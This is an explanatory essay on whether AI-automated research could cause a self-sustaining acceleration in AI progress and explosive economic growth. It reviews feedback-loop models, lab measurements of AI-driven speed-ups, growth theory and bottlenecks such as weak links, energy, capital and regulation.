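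Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily researchers and computing power for experiments can replace each other, using changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, partly because nobody knows which of these two cases is closer to the truth. They suggest an experiment in which a company gives teams random amounts of staff and computing power, but acknowledge that it would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

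One reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ideas, stop bad runs early and write code that gets more out of each chip. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote down a formula for how people, AI and computing power for experiments combine. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right formula, because it depends on how much extra intelligence helps and on how AI differs from people as a researcher. They also report that Eth and Davidson, like other researchers, found that past software progress was not enough to sustain itself without further feedback loops. On that evidence, the case for an explosion depends on what AI systems would add as researchers.

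A different worry is that better algorithms may be useful only on bigger computers. Hans Gundlach and co-authors estimated that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. The main example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the Transformer's advantage over the design it replaced increases as models grow.

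Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T)·T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. A laboratory with a fixed stock of computers would hit a ceiling, however many AI researchers it had.

But perhaps researchers found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have large computers. If computing power had stopped growing, they would have looked for methods that work well with small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the evidence on scale can support arguments for or against a software explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

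Past data can't settle whether software alone could produce an explosion in AI progress, because computing power and algorithms have improved together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computing power drives algorithmic progress. That assumption rules out a software-only explosion, and the model can still be fitted to the steady growth since 2019 in the length of tasks that AI can complete. A model in which algorithmic progress didn't depend on investment in computing power might fit the same data about as well.

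### People as the bottleneck

Human researchers may also become the scarce input. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the economist Benjamin Jones has argued that extra computing power adds less and less to research if human labour does not keep up. Suppose an engineer spends three days writing a program and one day checking it. If AI writes the program instantly, the engineer can produce four times as much, but further improvements in writing won't raise output because each program still takes a day to check.

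In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude produces it. The company was already using Claude for part of the checking. Anthropic found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Choosing which problems to work on is harder to hand over to AI. Anthropic accepts that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about goals, but argues that this matters less than it seems because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while breakthroughs like the Transformer arrive years apart. This describes the past decade reasonably well, but it gives weaker support for an acceleration that has to continue through many generations of models, since the small fixes to any one design presumably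 run out eventually.

Running more copies of the AI is another way around a shortage of people, but copies of one model are likely to produce many of the same ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train as fast as possible. People who had contributed improvements estimated that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

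Agents seem to find the easy gains quickly and then get stuck. If that is generally true, a laboratory gains much less from a million copies of today's model than from a slightly better model. But the agent curve comes from one run on one task, so it is weak evidence of how newer models would do.

This matters for the loop because software can enlarge the AI workforce in two ways. Better training algorithms produce more capable models, while better inference algorithms reduce the computation needed to run a finished model, so the same chips can run more copies. In the version of the economic model that includes both, the second route can push the total past the threshold even when the first falls short. Based on the NanoGPT test, Cunningham and colleagues judge that the second route is currently weak.

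### Spurts

Even a real self-sustaining acceleration could be short, because AI is bound to be better at some parts of building a model than at others. Once it has improved the parts it does well, improving them further may stop mattering.

A training run might cost $100 million, half for a process that AI can make more efficient and half for one that it can't. A tenfold improvement in the first process would cut the total to $55 million. A second would cut it only to $50.5 million, and further improvements could never bring it below $50 million. Progress would look explosive at first, because AI makes training cheaper and the savings pay for better AI. It would stall once the other process accounted for nearly all the cost, unless AI learned to improve that process too.

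Some techniques also have natural limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect smaller gains from designing new kinds of model, because a proper test takes many.

A series of spurts might still add up to a long acceleration if AI cleared each obstacle soon after reaching it. The dispute over Hanson's growth modes similarly depends on whether another mode arrives.

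### Better at AI research, but not at everything else

AI could also keep getting better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the work that makes up most of the economy. The core loop requires only the ability to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and contrast it with the broad capabilities that raise economic output.

In their model, algorithmic efficiency accelerates when the strength of the loop is above 1. Broad capabilities accelerate as well when the sum of that strength and a second term is above 1. The second term measures how the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities changes as efficiency rises. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, but each 1% rise in efficiency weakens the effect on broad capabilities by 0.3%. The sum is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so algorithms improve ever faster while the growth of broad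 capabilities slows.

The acceleration could be narrow if broad capabilities depend on data that algorithms cannot replace. A program for speeding up code gets a clear score within minutes, but it may take two years to see whether an AI managing a building project made good decisions, and no two projects are alike. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to reach software, games, mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry first.

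They acknowledge that the line between narrow and broad is not sharp. An AI that only tried to improve benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would also help with building projects. But the distinction is still a good reason not to treat a faster rise in AI benchmark scores as a forecast for GDP.

### How much faster the laboratories have become

Anthropic has published several measures of how much of its own work Claude does.

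| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | a few percent (before February 2025) | over 80% (May) |
| Code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8 times (second quarter) |
| Average speed-up on a test of improving training code | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April) |
| How often Claude's next research step beat the researcher's | 51% (model from November 2025) | 64% (April) |

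None of these figures measures research progress. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In the test of training code, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up, so the starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement. The NanoGPT contest, where people had already found most of the obvious gains, is closer to what a laboratory faces. The comparison of research steps used 129 moments that Anthropic had picked because the researcher had taken a detour. This made the comparison easier for Claude than usual, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone.

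The most impressive case is probably an experiment on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of AI agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

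Overall progress also speeds up less than the individual tasks that AI accelerates. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, overall AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of progress. If the same relationship holds, a true fourfold speed-up of engineers would make overall progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

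A team from METR tried to measure overall progress directly by spending 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 times. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, so it mostly covers tasks with clear answers.

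The estimate is quite sensitive to method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including models from other companies gives 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

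METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is too high. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

When AI makes a company's researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy more computers for their experiments. Suppose AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its computing power to match. Progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46%, so Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Because the extra computers are an outside input, on his account less of the speed-up would count towards a self-sustaining acceleration.

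### What a doubled pace implies

A feedback loop well below the threshold can still double the pace of progress. If the loop has a strength of ½, each speed-up leads to another half as large, and the total comes to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. This is a growth effect. Progress eventually runs twice as fast but doesn't keep accelerating, as long as the number of people and the amount of computing power keep growing as before.

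By this rough arithmetic, a 1.9-fold pace corresponds to a loop strength of 0.47 if AI caused all of the acceleration, 0.42 if it caused 80%, and about 0.3 if it caused half. Cunningham and colleagues calculated 0.56 from entirely different data. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures could be too low. Better models take time to affect research, so the pace may still be rising towards what the present loop can support, and the loop gets stronger as models improve. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

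Anthropic's rules for when to take extra precautions use a threshold of this weaker kind. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The acceleration would compound in this way only if the loop is stronger than 1.

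OpenAI has published a measure on which progress has sped up even more. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. This could reflect better algorithms, larger training runs or better data, and only better algorithms would be evidence for a loop in software. Predicting code is also a very narrow capability.

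Anthropic replied with its own figures in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Kaplan adds that outsiders' estimates have typically been too high.

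If so, algorithms have probably improved faster than the threefold rate behind the 15% threshold. Claude gained 16 index points in at most 19 months, between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If the two models took the same computing power to train, the whole gain must come from better algorithms, whose efficiency would have risen about 12-fold, or nearly fivefold a year at the least. With research effort still tripling each year, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 11% per point. The observed gain of 9% would still be too small, but not by much. Kaplan nevertheless calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the view that algorithms improve quickly because laboratories have enough of it to run many experiments.

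## An economy run by machines: explosion or bottlenecks

AI research directly produces better software, but total output also includes houses, meals, surgery and school lessons, and people still do much of the work these require. In most growth models, output explodes once machines can do nearly all of that work, because an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise people. Economists disagree about what share of the work machines must be able to do before this happens, and how soon they could reach it.

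### Machines that build machines

In the usual production function, doubling the stock of machines raises output by only 26%, because the same number of people have to run them. Suppose instead that a machine can do anything a person can. Trammell and Korinek write this extreme case as a plain sum, here with different letters:

Y = mK + hL

K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers, and m and h are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output in new machines, and a fraction d of the old ones wears out every year, the stock of machines eventually grows by

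s·m − d

per year. Nothing in this expression shrinks as machines pile up, so growth no longer depends on the supply of workers. It does depend heavily on m, which is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The table assumes that people invest 25% of output and that 5% of machines wear out.

| Machines that one machine can build in a year | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 0.29 | 2% |
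| 0.5 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 45% |

The first row matches today's economy, in which capital is worth about 3.5 years of output. If machines replaced people but still cost 3.5 times what they produced in a year, growth would not speed up at all. Trammell and Korinek's result that automated production brings rapid growth therefore holds only if the machines pay for themselves fairly quickly.

If m is constant, growth jumps to a higher rate and stays there (a growth effect). If engineers keep improving the machines, growth accelerates. When m starts at 1 and rises by 5% a year, growth increases from 20% to 36% after ten years and 61% after twenty, though output stays finite at every date. Workers' share of income falls towards zero in both cases.

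Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how cheap an AI worker would have to be. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if the computing equipment and electricity to replace one worker cost less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is again the share of output that people invest. At a share of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. That was also their estimate of the actual cost, based on 2023 hardware prices and a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the true number were ten times higher, people would have to invest everything they produce. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies, so it suits accountants better than plumbers.

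This can happen eventually even if machines do not become cheap quickly. Suppose a machine that could do any job cost 20 times a worker's wage. If wages rose by 2% a year and the machine's cost stayed constant, it would become worth buying after about 150 years. If its cost instead fell by 10% a year, that would take 24 years.

### Automating production or automating research

Machines could also do the research that makes machines better. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out when the combination leads to constant, rising or infinite growth. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do and x their share of research tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. In Trammell and Korinek's version, output is proportional to A·K^a and productivity grows at a rate proportional to

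K^x / A^β

where β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Because people invest a constant share of output, K grows along with output, which makes it proportional to A^(1/(1−a)). Substituting this gives a growth rate of productivity proportional to

A^(x/(1−a) − β)

With a constant population, growth slows if x/(1−a) is less than β, stays constant if the two are equal, and reaches infinity at a finite date if x/(1−a) is greater than β. In an intermediate case, where machines do all production but technology improves at a constant rate regardless of research effort, growth keeps rising without ever reaching infinity.

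Estimates for the American economy put β at about 3 when researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

| Machines' share of production | Machines' share of research | x/(1−a) | Growth with a constant population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 0.5 | slows |
| 33% | 100% | 1.5 | slows |
| 75% | 75% | 3 | constant |
| 80% | 80% | 4 | infinite at a finite date |
| 90% | 33% | 3.3 | infinite at a finite date |

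Growth explodes if machines do 90% of production and a third of research, but not if they do all the research and only a third of production. This is why Trammell and Korinek consider automating production the more reliable route to an explosion. If the population keeps growing, automating research alone would raise long-run productivity growth somewhat, from a third of the population growth rate to half, on their estimates.

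Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months. In the short run, research could therefore surge for years before ideas became too hard to find, and the surge might produce the machines that automate everything else. Feedback within AI research, if strong enough, would add to the surge.

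More researchers may not help much if experiments have to be run one after another. Short-lived profits could also limit research. A company that invents a better process earns money from it only until a rival improves on it, so if improvements came every month, few companies would pay to develop the next one.

All of these results come from applying models beyond the growth of about 2% a year that economists built them to explain. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* warns that simplifications that are harmless in familiar conditions may matter a great deal outside them. The elasticity of 1 in the table is probably one such simplification.

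### One task a thousand times better

Suppose an economy needs only two tasks, writing software and caring for patients, and the elasticity of substitution between them is ½. Output compared with today is then

Y = 1 / (s/x + (1−s)/z)

where s is software's share of spending today, and x and z are the amounts of software and care compared with today. AI now makes programmers a thousand times more productive, while carers work as before.

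| Software's share of spending today | Output if everyone keeps their job | Output if workers can move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |
| 67% | 3.0 times | 8.0 times |
| 90% | 9.9 times | 61 times |

If software starts with half of all spending and nobody changes jobs, output slightly less than doubles. A further thousandfold improvement in programming would add only 0.1%. Nearly all spending then goes to care, because software is almost free and care is the weak link, the task that holds back the rest. The last column is higher because most programmers become carers, which eases the shortage of care. How much AI raises output depends partly on how well displaced workers can do the remaining jobs.

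Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists behind the growth conditions above, made this objection when he reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* quotes him as writing that the better technologies get, "the more we are left struggling with what those technologies don't do".

The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who noticed that industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending. Aghion and his co-authors used it to show that growth can stay constant even when machines do almost everything. Automating a new task raises the share of income that goes to machines, but tasks automated earlier keep getting cheaper, which lowers that share. The two effects can cancel out for a very long time.

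### Removing one bottleneck after another

The two-task example is incomplete, because AI could go on to automate part of the care work. If machines are so plentiful that only human tasks limit output, then at an elasticity of ½, output is proportional to 1/u², where u is the share of tasks that people still do. Halving that share quadruples output, because twice as many people work on each remaining task and half as many tasks limit output.

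| Time for the remaining human tasks to halve | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 70 years | 2% |
| 30 years | 4.7% |
| 20 years | 7.2% |
| 10 years | 15% |
| 5 years | 32% |

On this simple view, two centuries of automation are compatible with steady 2% growth, and faster growth requires automation to speed up. For growth to pass Nordhaus's threshold of 20%, machines would have to take over half of the remaining human tasks every seven or eight years. If they stopped with a tenth of the tasks still done by people, output would end up a hundred times higher, but this would be a level effect because the extra growth would end.

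In a preliminary paper, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure this process in American data. They estimate that machines' productivity on a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automating a task may bring little benefit at first, but at that rate the machine's productivity relative to a worker's will at least double in 25 years. In their account, automation's main benefit is moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

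They also assume an elasticity below ½, which makes weak links limit output more. At ¼, halving the remaining human tasks multiplies output by 2.5, compared with 4 at ½. Nobody has measured this elasticity well for AI. Published estimates between tasks or occupations range from below one to above one, and at one or above there are no weak links in this sense.

In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese edition of his *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article, Charles Jones (2026) argues that weak links will slow AI's effect on growth without cancelling it. He thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links, but he expects the transition to take decades. In the table above, 5% growth corresponds to halving the remaining human tasks about every 28 years.

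One objection to this arithmetic is that the list of tasks keeps growing. A century ago nobody was a web developer, and people have repeatedly found new work as machines took over the old. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, so a machine with all of them can do new jobs as well as old ones. Their reply is persuasive about the end point but is little help in predicting the next ten years, when machines may have most of these abilities but lack a few.

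Machines can also be scarce. If automation advances faster than people can build the equipment, an extra machine merely replaces a worker, and growth depends on how fast machines can multiply, as in the first table.

### What a saving is worth

For the next few years, most forecasts use a simpler rule, which economists call Hulten's theorem. If AI cuts the cost of some tasks, productivity in the whole economy rises by about the share of spending on those tasks times the saving on each. A firm that spends 10% of its budget on accounting and halves the cost saves 5%. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the rule out as four factors:

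productivity gain ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those where it pays × labour's share of costs × gain per task

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first released in 2024) estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu explained the inputs in a newspaper column, *Don’t Believe the AI Hype* (reposted by nhac.vn). Experiments with writing and customer service suggested that AI saved 27% of labour costs, or 14.4% of all costs. He expected AI to affect 4.6% of tasks, and multiplying that by the 14.4% saving gives 0.66%.

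MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula and reached a very different answer. Acemoglu's pessimism therefore comes from his inputs, not from the theorem. His estimates of cost savings were based on early chatbots that helped people with short tasks, while today's agents can complete a day's programming by themselves.

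This kind of rule can also produce only a level effect, because it just multiplies a share by a saving. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this leaves out the most important channels, such as research that relies more on computing, which might double productivity growth. The objection is fair for a forecast covering decades but matters less over ten years, because new ideas take time to spread.

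### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule within a full model of the American economy. In the model, the elasticity between tasks is ½, and AI affects only cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employs 62% of American workers. The researchers work at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI. They don't say how likely each scenario is.

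| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all human tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work AI is actually used for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
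| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all the work people did before, or almost half of cognitive work. The rule alone gives a productivity gain of about 14% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, since it uses the logarithm of the gain on each task). GDP rises by more than twice as much, mainly because the stock of machines, buildings and other capital in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. The modest scenario's productivity gain of 0.7% is close to Acemoglu's.

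In the model, AI does 1.4% of human tasks by mid-2026. Under the rule, this raises productivity by 0.25–0.4%, so about half of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years may already have arrived.

Faster research contributes little, raising the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030 even in the extreme scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says self-improving AI would probably drive that scenario, but the model assumes this improvement, and better research in the model does not make AI any better at automating work. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore cannot produce a singularity, and that it probably understates the effect of research.

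In this model, growth of 15% in 2030 is part of a transition, and the formulas imply a ceiling on output that the paper does not calculate. If AI did all cognitive work for free, people would be left with 38% of today's human tasks. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of ½, plentiful capital and everyone back in work, output would be about seven times what it would have been without AI. Growth would average about 12% a year if this gain took 20 years, or about 6% if it took 50, before returning to 2%. The ceiling would be only 2.7 times output without AI if tasks could not replace each other at all, but about 50 times if the elasticity were ¾. Output could rise above these ceilings only with robots.

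By a rough calculation from its figures, the extreme scenario would also require the United States to invest around three quarters of its output from mid-2026 to 2030, compared with about a quarter normally. The model allows foreigners to finance some of this, but somebody would still have to make the equipment. When Korinek and colleagues make capital harder to obtain, GDP in 2030 is 21% above its path without AI instead of 32%, and average wages fall.

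They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do. In the model, the typical answers imply growth of 5.3% a year by 2030, close to the substantial scenario.

### Models in which investors respond

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios fix AI's progress in advance, whereas in GATE, a model from Epoch AI, progress depends on investment. Investors pay for computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Trammell and Korinek report that GATE, like some other recent models of this feedback, predicts nearly full automation of research within several years and rapid economic growth afterwards.

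A model in which investors correctly foresee huge returns and act on them at once will tend to produce an explosion. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from Epoch AI, therefore compares the default run with one that makes investors uncertain, includes benefits from AI development that investors don't capture, and makes it costly for workers to change jobs. After this exercise, Epoch AI's researchers thought explosive growth was possible in more circumstances than they had before. They accept that no single model can include every bottleneck, but they also worry that adding bottlenecks until growth looks reasonable amounts to choosing the answer in advance.

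The growth rates in the GATE model depend on assumptions about how much computing power it takes to automate a job. Nobody knows the real amount, so the model is more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting when growth would explode.

RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* tests the effect of one assumption, that AI agents work on their own. In its simulations, an economy with such agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average than one in which AI remains a tool for people, and is about 3.6 times as large by 2045. The median difference is 2.6 points, so a minority of very fast simulations pulls up the average. RAND also assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition costs little.

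### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to explode but think growth is extremely unlikely to exceed 10% a year in the next 10–15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline and have bet money on a related claim.

They suggest asking how rich a country will be instead of how fast it will grow. At 4.7% a year, an economy doubles in 15 years, while at 16.6% it grows tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. The historian Ian Morris makes a similar point in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*. Even at 3.5% a year, the world economy would grow about thirtyfold in a century, and he doesn't think it could do that by producing more of the same things.

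This is a good check on careless forecasts but weak evidence against growth itself. In 1978, few people would have guessed that China's output would rise 20-fold in 32 years.

Moll and Imas's main argument is that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, instead of shifting to human services or scarce materials.
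- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

If each of the five conditions had an independent 60% chance of holding, all five would hold about 8% of the time. But their chances are correlated, since AI good enough to automate most jobs would probably also be good at research.

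The fifth condition also seems stronger than necessary. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production can raise growth enormously without any acceleration in technology, and the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with almost no contribution from research. For a burst of a few years, the first three conditions matter most. The second restates the weak-link argument, and consumers' tastes are one source of weak links, since people may go on paying for human teachers, priests and athletes even when machines could replace them.

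### Land, energy and construction

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth and found none of them decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They mainly complain that critics often name a limit without calculating how much growth it would allow.

Scarce natural resources would prevent a true singularity in production, but growth could still reach Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, long-run growth is the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs people can't multiply. Today that is mostly labour, which earns about two thirds of income, so technical progress of 1% a year gives growth of 1.5%. If machines replaced labour, only natural resources such as land and minerals would be left, and these earn less than 5% of income today. With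 a share of 5%, the same technical progress would give growth of 20%.

That result assumes that land's share stays at 5%. If resources became a weak link, their share would rise and growth would slow.

Energy sets a distant physical limit. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use. If energy use grew in step with output, it would match the energy from sunlight after 430 years at 2% annual growth, but after 47 years at 20%. Explosive growth would therefore have to become far less energy-intensive or end within a few decades.

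Energy is probably a tighter limit in the short run. Trammell and Korinek note that other inputs are poor substitutes for energy at first but much better ones over longer periods. For example, a data centre can't run on a power station that is still under construction.

The same is true of capital in general. With capital worth 3.5 years of output and 5% of it wearing out each year, an economy must invest about 25% of its output to grow by 2% a year, 53% to grow by 10%, and 88% to grow by 20%. East Asia's fastest-growing countries grew by about 10% a year, and they could buy foreign machines and copy known methods. Sustaining 20% growth would require equipment that produces far more for its cost than today's does. Computers have improved fast enough for this, but houses, roads and power lines have not. Robots could speed up construction once there were enough of them, but people would have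 to build the first generations at the usual pace.

### Who would buy it all

Martin Ford, a writer on automation, argued that an economy left without jobs by automation would have to decline, because workers are also its customers. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* discusses his argument.

In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP with AI is 132 for every 100 it would have been without AI. Workers earn about 60 in total either way, while owners of capital earn about 72 instead of 40. Somebody has to buy the additional 32 of output, but most of the additional income goes to people who already have plenty.

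The owners could spend their income on machines. In the simplest model of explosive growth, investment keeps output growing, so spending need not fall short. But firms invest because they expect to sell something eventually, and they may stop investing if unemployment frightens everyone else into saving. Korinek and colleagues leave out this feedback. A slump could well delay an explosion for years, but it is less convincing as a permanent limit, because governments could tax the owners and give the money to people who would spend it.

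The economist Diane Coyle raises a different problem with demand in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). Most studies estimate how much AI will increase productivity, and few examine what people will use the extra output for. Growth comes from meeting needs and wants, so more reports, adverts and software won't raise it much if people mainly want better housing and care. Her argument also leads to the weak-link result, because AI has to become useful in the parts of life where people still want more.

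In *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Korinek told Michigan Public that even an amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. His scenarios assume different levels of adoption, with AI doing a fifth of the work it could do by 2030 in the modest case and three fifths in the extreme one. If it did only a fifth of that work in the extreme case, the immediate gain in productivity would be about 5% instead of 14%.

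### Rules that keep people in the loop

Regulation could stop an explosion more surely than any shortage, since governments could forbid the necessary AI systems. Erdil and Besiroglu take this possibility seriously but doubt that a ban would last. If a country grew by 20% a year while its neighbours grew by 2%, its economy would become five times as large relative to theirs in ten years. Every government would be tempted to break a common ban, which falling training costs would also make harder to enforce.

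More ordinary rules might have much of the same effect without any global agreement. Many countries require a licensed person to prescribe drugs, sign off a building or judge a case, and each such rule creates a weak link. If rules like these permanently reserved a fifth of today's human tasks for people, the formula for plentiful machines would still allow output to rise 25-fold. The rules would limit how far output could rise, but they might hardly slow the first few doublings unless they protected the tasks that were already holding up the rest, such as granting planning permission for power stations.

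### An explosion that GDP might miss

Even an explosion in AI output might raise measured GDP growth only modestly. GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth rates of all goods and services, weighted by their shares of spending. If AI services doubled every year but took only 3% of spending, they would add about 3 percentage points to growth. If they then became so cheap that their share fell to 1%, the same doubling would add only about 1 point, even though people had far more of them.

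Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that, once new products are taken into account, we cannot determine from theory alone whether full automation would raise measured GDP growth. An economy could then change radically while its official growth rate stayed in single digits.

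## Testing today's economy for a break in growth

Output growth is the most direct sign of an economic singularity, but it may be one of the last to appear, so economists also look at quantities that should change as machines replace people, such as the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Nordhaus proposed six such tests and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

### Six tests and two weak positives

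Nordhaus first tested whether people spend a rising share of their income on the goods whose prices fall fastest. If they did, the industries that improve fastest would come to dominate the economy and pull up average growth. Across 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012, he found that spending tended to shift slightly away from such goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift towards them could only raise growth to the rate of the fastest-improving industry.

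Growth without any upper limit has to come from production. In his model, computers and software improve at a rate h, people invest a share s of output in them, and they replace labour so easily that labour eventually stops mattering. Output then grows at the rate

h + s·(Y/K)

where Y/K is what each unit of capital produces in a year. Better computers raise Y/K itself by h every year, so growth keeps rising. If h is 10%, s is 20% and each dollar of capital initially produces 30 cents a year, growth starts at 16% and reaches 26% after ten years and 54% after twenty.

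His six tests look for signs that an economy is on this path.

| Test | Why the model predicts it | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Otherwise labour becomes a bottleneck | About 1, with no way to tell which side | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Computers help produce better computers | A peak in the 1950s, and only 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
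| Rising capital share of income | Machines replace workers | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Effective computing capital multiplies | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Investment moves to what improves fastest | A rise, mostly in software and other intellectual property | Positive |
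| Hidden productivity gains | Statistics may miss better technology | No broad speed-up outside information technology | Negative |

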